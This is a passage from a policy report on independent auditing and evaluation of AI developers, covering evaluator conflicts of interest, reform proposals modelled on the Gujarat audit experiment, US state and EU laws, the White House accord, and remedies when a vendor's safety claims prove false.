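METR takes no fees from AI companies, so its conflict of interest is less obvious. In a report on one evaluation, it disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using the companies' products without paying for all the computing, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in that evaluation have close personal relationships with such staff. Some critics doubt that METR is independent, pointing to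 its links with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI.

METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives and that it controls its own research methods. It recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the consultancy Adelard and has evaluated AI for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. That defence is reasonable for a field with a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that its ties have not silenced it.

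On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the letter sets three minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings.

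Accenture seems to fail the second condition, unless its other work with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. METR appears to meet all three. But the conditions leave out some of the pressures that METR disclosed, including friendships and the wish to keep its access. They also allow a company to pay its evaluator directly. Marlow could pay a fixed fee whatever the result and then hire another evaluator after a bad report, so the evaluator's contract for the next year would still depend on its findings.

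Evaluators who need access have little power to refuse bad terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three people in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If he is right, an evaluator with excellent access to OpenAI's computers could still miss what its staff know.

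### Four ways to change the incentives

Proposals for reform differ in who would choose the evaluator, who would pay, and who would check the evaluator's work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | Marlow | Marlow | Peer reviewers or an accreditation body |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Marlow and its competitors, through the fund | The fund |
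| Licensed verifiers | Marlow, from an approved list | Usually Marlow | The licensing agency |
| Supervisor of auditors | Marlow | Marlow | The supervisor |
| Government testing | The government, which does the work itself | Mainly taxpayers | Mostly the government itself |

**A pooled fund** is the closest of these to the Gujarat system. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so an assessor who criticised Marlow would not risk losing a contract with Marlow.

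The companies would still supply most of the money and could reduce it if they disliked the results. Anyone who wanted to influence assessments would also target the people running the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to manage it, partly because competitors who pool their resources can face antitrust problems. They also suggest that assessors change companies after a set period. Gujarat already required rotation before the experiment, but auditors still filed false reports, so rotation is unlikely to be enough by itself.

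Random assignment would work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat because the field is so small. With hundreds of plants and many auditors, a plant has little chance to reward its assigned auditor for a lenient report. If six AI companies shared five qualified evaluators, each evaluator would expect to assess every company again, and might hope for a job at one of them.

**Licensed verifiers** are private organisations that a government has approved to check AI companies. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws to license them, argues for this approach in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. In it, Shea Brown of BABL AI says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", because consultants with impressive profiles may never have done this kind of assessment. Clients would know from a licence that someone had examined the verifier's competence and conflicts of interest. Several private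 verifiers could also try different methods, and would probably adapt faster than a government department.

But licensing did not make Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. A licence's value also depends on the standards behind it. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of the state's law on AI auditors for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but her point is consistent with the shortage of shared criteria that Brown and other AI auditors describe.

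**A supervisor of auditors** would let Marlow choose its auditor but inspect the auditor's work and punish bad audits. The precedent is the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It decides who may audit companies listed in the United States, investigates auditors and can fine them. A supervisor could review many auditors' files together and repeat some of their tests, as the technical agency did in Gujarat.

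How often a supervisor would have to recheck audits depends on the size of the market. Suppose it rechecks one audit in five, chosen at random. An auditor who does 15 audits a year has about a 4% chance of avoiding a recheck, while one who does three has a 51% chance. AI evaluators do a small number of large audits, so their supervisor would need to recheck a bigger share.

Unlike the PCAOB, an AI supervisor would have few detailed standards to judge auditors against, and it would compete with auditors and AI companies for the same scarce experts. The PCAOB's creation also left the basic conflict of interest in place, because companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law that created the PCAOB did not require it.

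**Government testing** removes the fee. A public agency does not need Marlow's business, and it may know about threats that intelligence services won't share with a private firm. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute already do some of this testing.

But governments have interests of their own, such as helping domestic companies grow, and they can be more secretive than the companies they test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a US framework for leading models that the government has not made public. If the hospital can't read the criteria, it has to trust a government pass much as it would have to trust Marlow. Public inspectors can also do poor work. Gujarat's High Court set up the private audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections had failed.

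Nobody has tested any of these arrangements on AI companies as Duflo and colleagues tested theirs on industrial plants. The Gujarat results most support a combination in which someone other than the company chooses and pays the evaluator, a second team repeats part of the work, and a regulator acts on the findings. A pooled fund without rechecks, or a supervisor who never repeats a test, would leave out part of what the experiment tested.

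### What the law requires

Few laws yet require an outsider to check an AI developer's safety claims, and the broadest of them will not apply until 2028.

| Rule | Who it covers | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The largest developers | Yes, every year from January 2028 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The largest developers | Not every year; accounts differ on whether it requires one audit |
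| California, SB 53 | The largest developers | No |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No; they regulate who may do the checking |
| California, SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes, for child safety |
| EU AI Act | Developers of large general-purpose models | No, it recommends one |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | In some cases |

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), auditors must have expertise in the safety of such models and be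 free of financial conflicts. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complied with the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the state will see the full report. The National Law Review article says the company sends the state the redacted version, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says officials receive the full one. A regulator who sees only redacted evidence would have to rely on the auditor's judgement, as readers of METR's November report on Anthropic did.

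TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The objection is fair when a company's framework is vague, because the auditor then has no usable criteria. The law may encourage vague frameworks, because an auditor can more easily find a company compliant if it has promised little.

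Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI endorsed it as one of the strongest laws of its kind in the country, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). When large companies welcome a law, people often suspect regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself or to burden smaller competitors. The revenue threshold exempts small developers from the audits, but the worry that the rules suit the large ones is harder to dismiss, because each company will write the framework that its auditor applies.

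WTOP News reports that New York's RAISE Act required a single independent audit when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. Mondaq instead calls the Illinois rule the first to require third-party audits of large developers. Both accounts imply that New York does not require yearly audits.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives a conduct claim like Marlow's some legal force, but the law does not require the company to hire anyone to check the claim. Two California laws from September 2026 deal with the auditors.

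California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists several independence rules. For example, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months.

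Legislators weakened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later.

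SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, which no company is required to hire. These bodies must show the state that they have expertise in AI risks and manage their conflicts of interest. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company they assess, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. They must also report changes in their funding each year.

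Governor Newsom ordered officials to implement both laws faster, with the criteria for verification organisations due by May 2027. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that he also asked experts to consider going much further, including by requiring leading developers to have a verification organisation on site and having these organisations verify the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file under state law.

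California has also introduced a narrower requirement, SB 1119, for independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) explains. The law would not apply to the hospital's letter-summarising tool.

**The European Union.** The AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. Koivula and Tlaie say the Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, requires independent assessment in certain situations. A signatory may therefore take on a duty that the Act does not impose on everyone.

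### The White House accord

Federal policy relies on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord says companies that train and deploy leading models should have four layers of checking: internal controls, an internal team that confirms the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

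The design borrows from financial reporting, where a board committee usually deals with the auditor so that the managers being examined don't. This could help with Marlow's conduct claim, because an auditor who found that Marlow had released a model without a review could report this to directors who had not made that decision. But the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the committee receive the auditor's reports but does not state that the committee hires the auditor, so managers could still choose who it is.

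NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could give auditors the shared criteria they lack, but the audited companies would be writing them.

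Supporters can fairly say that a public promise is better than none. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called every major American lab's commitment to several layers of audits and reviews a significant positive step. The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord marks a change for an administration that had distrusted the groups best placed to do the work, partly because many had links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. According to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Sacks, who attended the White House meeting, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

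### When a claim proves false

Suppose the hospital learns that Marlow released a model without a safety review, despite its public claim. What happens next depends on where Marlow made the claim, how large the company is, and who is willing to act.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its own framework. If Marlow is large enough to be covered and its framework promises a review before each release, falsely claiming to have done one could break the law. A false claim about encrypting patient letters probably would not, unless the framework covered encryption. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a civil case under the Act, so the hospital would have to persuade the Attorney General to bring one.

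The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties apply only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, so the fine for a first violation of them is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost roughly $1 million too. A fine of that size would not deter a large developer much, but bad publicity and lost customers might if the violation became public.

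General consumer protection law covers more kinds of claims. In the United States, the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers about any subject, including certifiers. Its case against the seal company TRUSTe concerned TRUSTe's claims about its own yearly checks. An AI assurer that promised quarterly attack tests and skipped them could face a similar complaint.

California can also investigate auditors on its registry, remove them and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the registry's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

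A good audit report could help Marlow in court, though less than it would have under early drafts of SB 813. One draft made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Under a later draft, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This limit seems sensible, because if a certificate had protected Marlow from most lawsuits, the company would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier, and patients would have suffered the consequences of a bad audit.

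The law is much less clear about whether an injured person could sue the assurer. Fathom says the division of responsibility between evaluator, developer and deployer is almost entirely unresolved, and argues that this uncertainty discourages evaluators from entering the field. Some liability would give assurers a reason to be careful, but unlimited liability might leave only firms that write conclusions too cautious to be useful.

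The hospital can act before legislators settle this. It can write Marlow's three claims into its contract, exactly as an assurer tested them, and require Marlow to report any lapsed result within a fixed number of days. It can also ask for the right to stop using the service, recover its costs, and choose the assurer for the next test. Marlow might refuse a single hospital, but a group of hospitals buying together would have more bargaining power and could share the cost of an assurer who worked for them.
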